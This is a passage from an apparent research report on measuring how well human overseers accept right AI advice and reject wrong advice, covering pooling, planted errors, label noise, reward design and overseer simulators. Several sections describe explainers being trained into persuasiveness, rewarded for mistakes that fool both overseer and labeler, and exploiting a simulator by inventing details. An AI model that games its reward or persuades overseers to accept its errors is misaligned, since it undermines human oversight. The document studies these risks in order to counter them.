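There are two ways to combine results from many overseers. One is to calculate RSR for each person and average the results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) does this and uses the per-person figures to analyse how much participants differed. The other is to add up everyone's cases and then divide once.

Per-person estimates are unreliable when wrong advice is rare. Suppose each overseer makes 20 decisions and 7% of decisions count towards RSR. The chance that none of an overseer's decisions count is 0.93²⁰, so about 23% of overseers have no RSR. Another 35% have exactly one decision that counts, which makes their RSR either 0 or 1. At 98% AI accuracy, 75% have no RSR. Almost every overseer has a RAIR in both situations.

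Dropping the people without an RSR can bias the average, because overseers who are often wrong unaided have fewer right answers that wrong advice could contradict, and so are more likely to be dropped. Suppose half the overseers get 90% of reviews right unaided and reject 90% of the wrong advice that contradicts a right answer, while the other half get 50% right and reject 50%. The average RSR across people is 0.70. With 20 decisions each and an AI that is right 90% of the time, 15% of the stronger group and 36% of the weaker group drop out, and the average among those who remain is 0.73.

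Pooling the overseers' decisions before calculating a rate keeps everyone's data. If three overseers reject 1 of 1, 0 of 1 and 6 of 8 wrong verdicts, the average of their individual rates is 0.58, while the pooled rate is 7/10. Pooling is also more precise. With 50 similar overseers making 20 decisions each, the pooled rate has a standard error of about 0.055, compared with 0.061 for the average of individual rates.

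But pooling gives more weight to overseers with more cases, who are usually the better ones. In the example with a stronger and a weaker group, the pooled RSR of 0.76 is the share of correct first answers that overseers keep after wrong advice, but it doesn't describe how a typical overseer behaves. A developer should decide which of these the explainer is supposed to improve.

Neither method prevents the set of cases from changing during an experiment. If an explanation teaches people something, their initial answers will be right on more of the later reviews, and some of those reviews will then count towards RSR. People are likely to feel least sure about these newly correct answers, so a good explanation could lower RSR by adding harder cases to it. Comparing explainers on people's first few decisions reduces this problem but leaves even fewer cases.

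### Smoothing small counts

Sometimes a developer does need an estimate for each person or each explanation. Beta-binomial smoothing provides one by assuming that people's true rates vary around a group average, with a spread estimated from everyone's data. If a person rejected s of n wrong verdicts, the smoothed rate is

$$\frac{s + a}{n + a + b}$$

where a and b act like cases observed in advance. Suppose the group average is 0.70 and the spread makes the prior worth four cases, so that a is 2.8 and b is 1.2. Someone who rejected the only wrong verdict they saw gets 0.76 instead of 1, and someone who accepted it gets 0.56 instead of 0. A person with no cases gets 0.70. For a person who rejected 16 of 20, the smoothed rate is 0.78, close to the raw 0.80.

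Signal detection measures also need a correction because d′ becomes infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. The common "1/(2N) rule" replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to such data. The corrected d′ depends heavily on N. An overseer with a RAIR of 0.60 who accepts none of 14 wrong verdicts gets a d′ of 2.06, but one with the same RAIR who accepts none of 70 gets 2.70. With a single case, the rule erases the data because both 0 and 1 become 0.5. Pooling the counts before calculating d′ is safer.

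The balanced score needs no such correction, since it only adds the two rates. Ratios are much less stable. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. For the overseer in the example, the ratio is 0.60/0.30, or 2. With only 14 wrong verdicts, accepting two would give 4.2 and accepting six would give 1.4, and chance could easily produce either count.

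### Models and intervals that allow for people and items

A multilevel model estimates the explainer's effect while allowing for the fact that some people accept more advice and some cases are harder. For the disagreements, it could take the form

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{accept}) = \alpha + \beta R + \gamma E + \delta R E + v_i + u_j$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. R is 1 when the advice is right, E is 1 when the overseer sees the new explainer, v is the effect of person i and u is the effect of item j. We assume that the person effects and the item effects each follow a bell curve, and we estimate the spread of each. The new explainer changes the log odds of accepting wrong advice by γ and of accepting right advice by γ + δ. To get RAIR and RSR, a developer therefore has to convert the predictions back into probabilities.

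Mishra and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with person and item effects, to all 3,840 decisions in their used-car experiment. The car effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.929 in log odds. If hotel reviews varied as much, overseers who rejected the AI's mistake 70% of the time on a review of average difficulty would reject it 48% of the time on a review one standard deviation harder and 86% of the time on a review one standard deviation easier.

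A small set of wrong verdicts can therefore give a misleading result no matter how many people see it. The used-car experiment had 16 listings with wrong advice. Part of the measured spread probably reflects whether the AI was right about the car. But even a standard deviation of 0.7 among those 16 listings would leave a standard error of about 4 points in the rejection rate for cars in general. Testing two explainers on the same items removes most of this error from the comparison, unless one explainer suits those items better.

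In the same model, the estimated spread between people was practically zero. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.115, which is what chance alone would produce with 16 answers each. But people may still have differed in how much advice they took. Accepting all advice raises accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong, so the two effects partly cancel in overall accuracy. A model of reliance should give each person separate effects for right and wrong advice, if there are enough decisions to estimate them.

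A bootstrap is simpler. The researcher randomly resamples the data with replacement, recalculates the balanced score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes this for an imagined experiment in which 200 people make 20 decisions each, with samples drawn from the 4,000 observations. If the researcher samples observations as though they were unrelated, the interval will be too narrow. In the hotel-review experiment, this would have given a standard error of around 2.1 points instead of 3. It is better to sample people, keeping all of each person's decisions, and to sample items as well if the result should hold for new cases.

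Resampling can't reveal variation that the data don't contain. If overseers reject all 14 wrong verdicts, every bootstrap sample gives an RSR of 1 and the bootstrap interval has no width. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could still be as low as 0.81.

### Showing people more wrong advice

The statistical remedies make better use of scarce cases, but a researcher can also choose tasks that produce more of them. Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that their AI was wrong on half of them, instead of its natural 14%. For a participant who began right on 55% of 16 reviews, this raised the number of cases for RSR from about 1.2 to about 4.4.

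The table shows the effect for 1,000 independent decisions by an overseer who is right 70% of the time unaided, with a RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.70.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Cases for RSR | Cases for RAIR | Standard error of RSR | Standard error of RAIR | Standard error of balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 294 | 0.122 | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 70 | 270 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.062 |
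| 20% | 140 | 240 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 40% | 280 | 180 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.047 |

Raising the share of wrong advice from 2% to 20% cuts the standard error of the balanced score by 60%, but raising it further to 50% hardly changes the error. A test with 20% wrong advice is also much closer to real use than one with 50%.

Some results need reweighting afterwards. Overall accuracy would be 68.5% in the half-wrong sample, and the researcher has to weight the results for right and wrong advice by their natural proportions to recover the real figure of 84.1%. RAIR and RSR don't need this adjustment, because each concerns only one kind of advice, but they do need reweighting if the sample changes the mix of mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues chose equal numbers of genuine reviews called fake and fake reviews called genuine. If overseers caught 80%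 of the first kind and 60% of the second, RSR would be 0.70 in the sample, but 0.76 in a setting where 80% of the relevant mistakes were of the first kind.

Items on which the AI has low confidence are another source of mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence test items. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the AI was right but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong. A shortage of wrong answers can't explain the missing gain, since the AI was wrong on most of these items. However, low-confidence mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than high-confidence ones, so RSR measured on these items may not apply to the rest.

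### People behave differently when mistakes are common

Reweighting assumes that people respond to a wrong verdict in the same way however often they meet one, but research on visual search gives strong reason to doubt this. Airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that appear in well under 1% of images, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials and one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "no target". Their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change reliably (0.13, with an interval that included zero).

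For an overseer, the AI's mistake is the target, and accepting the advice amounts to answering "no target". If the same effect applies, a test with a high share of wrong advice will make people more suspicious than they would be in practice. Suppose an overseer has a RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.70 in ordinary work, and the test raises their threshold for accepting advice by half a unit of d′. Their measured RAIR would then be 0.40 and their RSR 0.85. The balanced score would change less, from 0.30 to 0.25, but a developer who read the two rates separately would try to correct suspicion that the test itself had caused.

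The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The shift was also almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback after the practice reviews, so their participants had little chance to notice that the AI was wrong half the time. A test should match the feedback overseers get at work, which is usually late or absent.

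In mammography, the effect appears to hold for experts. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes cancers that readers found when half the cases contained cancer but missed when only 1% did. Readers in the 1% condition thought they were doing their real job, while those in the 50% condition knew they were in an experiment, so the conditions differed in more than prevalence. But thinking the cases were real would, if anything, have made readers more careful.

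Evidence from AI advice supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's listing of the trial, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate and spent less time on each résumé than those with the worse one. Better advice led people to check less, so a test with an artificially bad AI may well overstate how many mistakes people would catch with a good one.

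This biases comparisons between two explainers less than it biases absolute figures, since both explainers face equally suspicious overseers. But an explainer that mainly alerts people to possible mistakes might look useless in a test where they are already alert, even if it works well in practice.

### Planting mistakes in ordinary work

A developer can mix advice known to be wrong into the overseer's normal work instead of building a separate test. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, which inserts fake guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Officials use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

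Planting a few wrong verdicts makes the estimate of RSR much more precise. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, adding 50 wrong verdicts to 1,000 ordinary decisions raises the expected number of cases for estimating RSR from 14 to 49 and cuts the estimate's standard error from 0.12 to 0.065. But it also raises the share of wrong advice from 2% to 6.7%.

Planted cases change behaviour on ordinary cases too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T among L-shaped letters. The T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T, spread through the session, made students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting raised detection on ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the target that made up 80% of the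 planted ones, whose detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance.

That may be welcome if the aim is to keep overseers alert, but it makes planted cases a poor guide to how people behave without them. It also means that a high RSR on planted mistakes may not extend to other kinds of mistakes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors in general can only measure how well people detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

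The gain in detection isn't guaranteed either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. The second result would correspond to a higher RSR and a lower RAIR, so a developer who plants mistakes also has to keep measuring responses to correct advice.

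How obvious the planted errors are can affect the catch rate more than the explainer does. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the altered rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four, so using only the largest errors would have nearly doubled the catch rate compared with using only the smallest. The experts also objected to 10% of correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right (17%) or wrong (21%), so we can't infer much about their final decisions from how often they objected.

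Unrealistic plants cause the opposite problem to subtle ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that projected threats sometimes contain visual artefacts or appear in implausible scenes, which a screener could learn to spot. Similarly, an invented mistake in AI advice may not sound like the AI. It is better to plant the AI's own past mistakes, provided that overseers haven't already seen them.

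Even when the planted errors are realistic, nobody may know whether their mix resembles that of real errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false. A planted set with more omissions would have made every system look worse. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the set compares with errors in real papers. The study also did not count false alarms.

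Planted mistakes are therefore most useful for comparing explainers and for noticing when overseers become less vigilant. To estimate the real level of RSR, a developer still needs some cases from ordinary work, even if only enough to show whether the estimate from planted mistakes is badly wrong.

### What noise does to training

Training an explainer involves repeatedly choosing whatever scored best, which tends to favour scores that are too high by chance. Suppose a developer tests eight equally good explainers. If sampling errors are normally distributed, the highest of the eight scores will on average be 1.42 standard errors too high. At 98% AI accuracy and 1,000 decisions per explainer, the winner's balanced score will appear to be about 0.48 when it is really 0.30.

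Selection still helps if the explainers really differ, but less than it appears to. Suppose their true balanced scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the standard error of each measured score is 0.126. The winner will appear to be 19 points better than average but will really be about 2.6 points better. With perfect measurement, the winner would be 7 points better than average.

Dividing reward differences by their standard deviation can amplify noise. Shu and colleagues' procedure does this within each group of eight explanations. If the explanations in a group are equally good and the rewards come directly from a few people's decisions, the differences are all due to chance, and the division makes them as large as real ones. Shu and colleagues had an average of only 3.9 decisions for each pairing of text and explanation, which gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the pairing's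 accuracy. They avoided basing rewards directly on such small samples by training on a fitted model's predictions, which replaces sampling noise with the model's errors.

The precautions that developers take against noise bias training towards acceptance, because they give less weight to the less well-measured component. Random noise alone doesn't cause this bias, because rewards that are too high or too low by chance cancel out over a long enough run if every decision has the right weight.

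One such precaution is to keep only changes that bring a significant improvement. Suppose one change to an explainer raises RAIR by 5 points and another raises RSR by 5 points. The developer compares 1,000 decisions made with each change to 1,000 made with the old version. If the AI is 90% accurate, the RAIR gain will be significant 22% of the time and the RSR gain 9% of the time. At 98% accuracy, the figures are 24% and 5%. A change that raises RAIR and lowers RSR by the same amount will often show a significant gain in RAIR and no significant loss in RSR. Over many rounds, RAIR will determine most of the choices about which changes to keep, because it is measured more precisely, and the explainer will become more persuasive.

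Capping large rewards has a similar effect. At 98% AI accuracy, a correct rejection has to earn 22 points when a correct acceptance earns 1.05. A batch of 64 decisions has a 41% chance of containing no case for RSR, and a single correct rejection can dominate the next batch. A developer might cap rewards at 5 to prevent such jumps, but this raises the reward's slope from 0 to 0.77, most of the way to the 1 that comes from rewarding acceptance alone.

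The best remedy is to include a fixed number of cases for each component in every batch, for instance 100 for RAIR and 100 for RSR, and average the cases for each component before adding the two averages. Both components then influence every update, and no reward needs to be extreme. This requires oversampling the AI's mistakes or planting some. Larger batches of ordinary decisions also work, but at 98% AI accuracy a batch would need about 7,100 decisions to include 100 cases for RSR.

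Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards an average, can restore the incentive to defer if the developer applies it to each component separately. Suppose the prior for each rate counts as ten cases, and there are 14 observed cases for RSR and 294 for RAIR. The smoothed RSR then reflects only 58% of any change in the raw rate, while the smoothed RAIR reflects 97%. If an explanation makes overseers accept both correct and incorrect advice ten percentage points more often, the smoothed RAIR rises by 9.7 points but the smoothed RSR falls by only 5.8. The developer should instead shrink the balanced score as a whole, or shrink both components by the same factor.

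Another option is to reward a lower confidence bound, so that an explainer can't win through a high score on very few cases. The usual formula has a flaw here. If overseers accept everything, RAIR is 1 and RSR is 0, both estimated standard errors are zero, and the lower bound on the balanced score is zero. An explainer with a real balanced score of 0.08 can easily have a lower bound below zero and lose to blanket deference. Using the largest possible standard error for every explainer avoids this:

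$$\text{lower bound} = \text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1 - 1.645 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_R}}$$

The two n's are the numbers of cases for RAIR and RSR. The overseer in the example scores 0.19 on this bound at 90% AI accuracy and 0.075 at 98%. Blanket deference scores −0.11 and −0.23, respectively.

Whatever the reward, the developer should test the final explainer on decisions that were not used to choose it. In the example of eight equally good explainers, the winner's expected score on a fresh sample is its true score, 0.30. The fresh sample should also use new overseers and new items, since an explainer's high score can depend on the particular overseers or items in the original sample.

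### Late, missing and mistaken answers

Both components depend on knowing whether the advice was right, and outside an experiment the answer may come months later or never. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track AI systems that do research, suggests that companies record defects discovered later in AI outputs, how long each took to surface, and whether a person had reviewed the output. A developer could use such records to calculate RAIR and RSR if the company also stored the overseer's first answer.

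Late discovery can distort RSR because mistakes that the overseer accepted take longer to find than those they rejected. An overseer who rejects wrong advice has usually noticed a problem, which makes the mistake easy to confirm. An accepted mistake stays hidden until it causes trouble. Suppose that after six months a company has confirmed 90% of the 49 wrong verdicts that the overseer rejected but only half of the 21 that they accepted. RSR will appear to be 0.81 instead of 0.70. A new explainer will look better than an old one because its accepted mistakes have had less time to surface, so comparisons should use decisions of the same age. Checking a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody has complained about, gives a better estimate.

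If no individual answers are available, a crude check is still possible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with the machine's measured error rate, since a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it. The check is crude because the two rates can match even when reviewers override the wrong cases.

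Available answers may also be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, acknowledges that it measures correctness by agreement with human labels, which are themselves judgements. On a question with two options, a wrong label turns a RAIR case into an RSR case, or vice versa. Because RAIR cases are much more common, wrong labels distort RSR far more than RAIR.

Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random. In the 1,000 decisions, 13.5 of the 270 cases for RAIR will appear to be AI mistakes, and 3.5 of the 70 real mistakes will appear to be right advice. The apparent values are

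$$\text{apparent RSR} = \text{RSR} - m\,(\text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1)$$

and the same for RAIR, where m is the share of mislabelled cases among those that seem to count towards the rate.

| | True value | 5% wrong labels, AI right 90% | 5% wrong labels, AI right 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Balanced score | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

At 98% AI accuracy, more than half of the AI's apparent mistakes are correct advice that was mislabeled, and collecting more decisions won't help. Random label errors don't reward blanket deference, because a balanced score of zero stays zero under the formula, but they do make good explainers harder to distinguish from useless ones. Rechecking the labels of the apparent mistakes removes most of the problem, and at 98% accuracy only about 28 of the disagreements are apparent mistakes.

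Label errors are much more damaging if the labelers are misled by the same explanations as the overseers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes AI research appear correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers label as correct 20 of the 21 wrong verdicts that the overseer accepted. RSR rises to 49/50, RAIR rises to 182/290, and the balanced score doubles from 0.30 to 0.61. An explainer trained on these labels would be rewarded for every mistake it persuaded both the overseer and the reviewer to accept. Labelers should therefore work without seeing the explanation, and preferably from evidence that the explainer didn't select.

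## Training the explainer on recorded or simulated overseer decisions

Developers can use recorded decisions to score explanations that overseers have already read. Training also requires scores for explanations nobody has read, because each adjustment to an explainer changes what it writes. Having people judge every new explanation would be slow, so researchers usually use an overseer simulator instead. This model is fitted to recorded human decisions and predicts how an overseer would respond to a new explanation.

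To train an explainer of hotel-review advice on the two reliance components, a developer would take five steps:

1. Collect decisions in the sequential set-up, showing different overseers different explanations of the same advice.
2. Fit the simulator. From the review, the first answer, the advice and the explanation, it predicts the probability A that the overseer will accept the advice. The developer leaves out the right answer, since overseers don't have it either.
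3. Score new explanations. The explainer writes several explanations for each piece of advice on a fresh set of reviews, and the simulator predicts A for each. With the same weights as in the reward for single decisions, an explanation of right advice earns A/q and an explanation of wrong advice earns (1 − A)/(1 − q).
4. Update the explainer so that it writes the better-scoring explanations more often, then score a new round.
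5. Test the finished explainer on new people and new reviews.

Training uses the right answer only to compute the reward. The explainer doesn't get the answer as input, so it has to learn which features of a review tend to go with wrong advice.

Shu and colleagues' method, HD-RL, follows the same steps on a different task, telling AI-written texts from human-written ones. Its reward is based on accuracy.

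### Fitting a simulator to 21,263 decisions

Shu and colleagues took 2,260 Reddit posts that predate ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 summarise each one, then rewrite it from the summary at about the same length. This gave 4,520 texts, half of them AI-written. They used 60% to collect decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final test, keeping each post and its rewrite in the same split.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each explained every text in the first portion with a list of two to six hints beginning "Look for", without giving a verdict. For each text, the researchers kept the two explanations that differed most. Volunteers on a public website read a text with one of these explanations, chose "human" or "AI", and immediately saw the right answer. They made 21,263 decisions, an average of 3.9 per text-explanation pair. They were right 51.3% of the time overall, 61.2% on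 human-written texts and 41.2% on AI-written ones.

That is too little data to train a whole language model to imitate readers without memorising the examples. Shu and colleagues instead left the open model Qwen 3.6 unchanged, gave it each text with its explanation, and extracted 5,120 numbers from its last layer. They trained five small neural networks to convert those numbers into the probability that a reader would answer "AI", and averaged the five predictions.

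The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on texts left out of the fitting, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the text, without the explanation. Readers answered "human" about 60% of the time, so always predicting "human" would have been about as accurate as the text-only version. Almost all of the simulator's improvement over that baseline therefore came from the explanation. This sensitivity is necessary for a reward that has to separate good and bad explanations of the same text.

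Shu and colleagues compare the simulator's 71.0% accuracy with a ceiling of 72.9%, the share of decisions that match the majority answer for their pairing. The narrow gap is not good evidence that the simulator had almost nothing left to learn, because the ceiling is measured on the same decisions that determine the majority. With four decisions for each pairing, the majority answer would match 69% of them even if every reader tossed a coin. If the 72.9% comes from groups of four, the best possible accuracy on new decisions should be no more than about 67%, which is below the simulator's 71.0%. Either the held-out texts were unusually predictable or Shu and colleagues calculated the ceiling in some other way.

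### Training and testing the explainer

The explainer was another copy of Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters. Its reward was the logarithmic one from earlier, r = 1 + ln p̂, where p̂ is the simulator's predicted probability that a reader decides correctly. An explanation gets a reward of 0.89 when p̂ is 90%, 0.31 at 50% and −1.30 at 10%. The floor of −5 applies only when p̂ is below 0.25%, so it limits the penalty for extreme predictions but rarely affects the reward.

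Shu and colleagues trained the explainer with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compared eight explanations of the same text. Because only the differences between the eight mattered, the explainer got no credit for an easy text. The researchers also subtracted a small penalty for length and another for drifting from the original model.

Each of the 693 volunteers in the test was assigned to one of four explainers, HD-RL or one of three comparisons, all built from the same Qwen model. The first comparison explainer used the same method as HD-RL, but with a simulator fitted to a language model's decisions. The second had to give its own verdict after the hints and was rewarded when that verdict was right. The third was the explainer trained on the approval of a language-model judge. The accuracy figures below are estimates from a multilevel model with effects for people and texts.

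| Explainer's training signal | Accuracy on human-written texts | Accuracy on AI-written texts | Overall | Sum of the two minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.27 |
| Synthetic decisions | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 0.10 |
| Its own verdict | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% | 0.09 |
| Approval by a model | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% | 0.02 |

HD-RL did better on both AI-written and human-written texts. If its hints had only made people answer "AI" more often, accuracy would have risen on the AI-written texts and fallen on the human-written ones.

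The size of the benefit is less certain than the ranking. No group read the texts without hints, so we can't compare 63.7% with unaided judgement. The groups also ranged in size from 119 people to 230. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce such a gap, though Shu and colleagues give it as the explanation. If some people left after seeing their first hints, the remaining groups might not be comparable. Those who stayed made a similar number of decisions in every group, between 10 and 12 on average, which is somewhat reassuring.

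The experiment doesn't measure reliance on advice because people saw no recommendation to accept or reject, so RAIR and RSR are undefined. But it does share one useful property with a reward based on both RAIR and RSR. Because the texts were balanced, pushing every reader towards the same answer gained no accuracy. The logarithm in the reward still slightly favoured an even split. Readers who answer "human" 60% of the time regardless of the text would give the explainer an average reward of 0.286, compared with 0.307 if they split evenly. Moving readers towards an even split can't raise accuracy on a balanced set, so it can't account for the result.

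The explainer rewarded for its own verdict classified 85.7% of texts correctly by itself. Anyone who adopted its verdicts would have beaten every group in the experiment by more than 20 percentage points. Shu and colleagues hid the verdicts to prevent anchoring and leave the decision to the reader, but on this task that choice lost a lot of accuracy. Displaying the verdicts would recover it, but the developer would then have to deal with readers who defer to every verdict.

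### Letting a language model play the overseer

Human decisions are expensive to collect, but a language model can produce thousands in an afternoon. For the synthetic comparison, Shu and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 act as a participant and make 21,263 decisions about texts with explanations. A simulator fitted to those decisions predicted them with a log loss of 0.13, compared with 0.50 for the simulator fitted to human decisions (lower is better). Yet people who read explanations from the explainer trained with the synthetic simulator were right only 55.1% of the time (the 95% interval starts at 50.9%).

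Fitting the synthetic reader more accurately didn't help, because it was a poor substitute for human readers. Qwen was right in 76.4% of its decisions, while people were barely better than chance. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI text. A reader who can work out the answer alone has little need for a hint, so we can learn little from its decisions about which hints would help someone who can't.

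An earlier experiment with a simulated reader went better, perhaps because the researchers prevented the reader from using its own knowledge. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a language model, the speaker, to answer trivia questions in a way that lets the simulated reader, the listener, judge whether the answer is right. The speaker is both adviser and explainer, since it supplies the answer and the wording around it.

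Mistral-7B wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 questions. A second model, the listener, estimated the probability that it would accept each reply. The researchers instructed the listener to ignore its prior knowledge, but it did not do this reliably, so they deleted the answer from each reply. This left the listener to base its estimate on tone, detail and stated confidence. A reply counted as accepted if its estimated probability exceeded the median, 0.66.

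The researchers ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

$$\text{right, accepted} = \text{wrong, rejected} \;>\; \text{right, rejected} \;>\; \text{wrong, accepted}$$

They used the ranking to build about 14,000 pairs of replies, each with a better and a worse one. They trained the speaker on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

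Five crowd workers then accepted or rejected replies to 100 new questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues dropped cases where a worker already knew the answer, leaving 79 replies from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The figures below for rejected wrong answers are calculated from their published counts.

| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
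| Wrong answers rejected | 10 of 42 (24%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| Sum of the two rates minus one | 0.08 | 0.40 |

People rejected far more wrong answers and accepted almost as many right ones, which is close to what an explainer trained on both components should achieve. Both models gave 37 right answers, so the improvement can't come from better answers. Some of it probably comes from replies such as "I don't know", which give a listener nothing to accept. The trained model declined to answer about a quarter of questions in an automated test, up from under 1%.

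A rise of 0.32 is about 2.4 standard errors if the decisions were independent, but they may not have been, because five people made all of them. Training made the speaker hedge more when it was wrong, but it also made the speaker sometimes sound scornful when it was right. One reply added "Duh" to its answer about Pearl Harbor. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want to work with such a teammate.

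Band, Li and colleagues (2024) also had success with simulated readers in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements of confidence, such as a 60% chance that a claim is correct. A simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. The probabilities that human readers then gave matched how often those readers were right much more closely than with a version of the model trained for factual accuracy, and the answers were at least as accurate.

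Band and colleagues argue that reading isn't hard to simulate. If a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, the reader only has to extract them. They also told both human and simulated readers to ignore background knowledge. By contrast, whether a vague hint helps someone spot AI writing depends on what that person knows and notices. A developer can reasonably use synthetic readers when the response depends almost entirely on what the text says, but should collect human decisions when it depends on the reader's own skill, as it usually does when an overseer checks AI advice.

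Later work, including *ConfTuner* (2025), which cites LACIE, also trains models to state their confidence in words. Stated confidence can help overseers decide when to accept advice, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee that it will. Band and colleagues point out that a model that always stated its average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right claims from wrong ones. They therefore checked both that their model's confidence matched its accuracy and that it varied widely.

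### When the explainer exploits the simulator

A simulator is reliable only for explanations like those in its data, but training moves the explainer towards whatever the simulator scores highest. The explainer may eventually produce text that the simulator overrates. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the real benefit stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Suppose that in the recorded hotel-review decisions, explanations that quoted a specific detail about the room helped people reject wrong advice. The details were real, and people checked them against the review. The simulator learns that specific details go with correct rejection, but it may not have learned to check whether the detail appears in the review. If it hasn't, an explainer that invents details would earn the same reward. Real overseers would look for the detail, fail to find it, and perhaps stop reading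 the explanations.

Sampling noise (see the previous section) also makes winners look too good, but more decisions of the same kind reduce it. Those extra decisions wouldn't correct this mistake, because the recorded explanations contain no invented details, so the developer needs decisions about the new explanations.

The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Its effect is easy to calculate. If training ran until it could improve no further, an explanation's probability would be proportional to

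$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(e)\,\exp(r/\beta)$$

where the first factor is its probability under the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shu and colleagues used a β of 0.04. With their logarithmic reward, the second factor is then proportional to p̂ raised to the 25th power. An explanation with a predicted success rate of 60% would gain a factor of 95 over one with a rate of 50%, because 1.2²⁵ is about 95. It would gain the same factor if the true rate were 50% and the simulator had simply overrated it by ten points. This ignores the length penalty and GRPO's rescaling of rewards, and a short training run stops well before that point. But it shows that the penalty slows over-optimisation without telling real improvements from mistakes.

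A developer can also repair a known weakness directly. Band and colleagues' simulated reader estimated each answer's probability separately, so the probabilities did not have to add up to 100%. A paragraph that made every answer look likely could have earned an undeserved high reward. The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty whenever the total differed from 100%.

Averaging several simulators helps only if they make different mistakes. The five networks in HD-RL shared the same data and the same 5,120 inputs, so they could easily make the same mistakes. A second simulator, fitted to different people with a different underlying model and used only for checking, would be safer. The best check is to show recent explanations to a small group of people during training and compare their decisions with the predictions. If predicted success rises and observed success doesn't, the developer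 should stop training, collect decisions on the new explanations and refit the simulator.

The simulator is likely to be least accurate at predicting when overseers correctly reject wrong advice. Suppose a developer collects 21,263 decisions about reviews from overseers who are right 70% of the time, with advice that is right 90% of the time. About 5,740 decisions would count towards RAIR and only about 1,490 towards RSR, so the simulator would have less training data for the cases that carry the largest reward. Oversampling wrong advice during collection is therefore as important for fitting the simulator as for estimating the rates.

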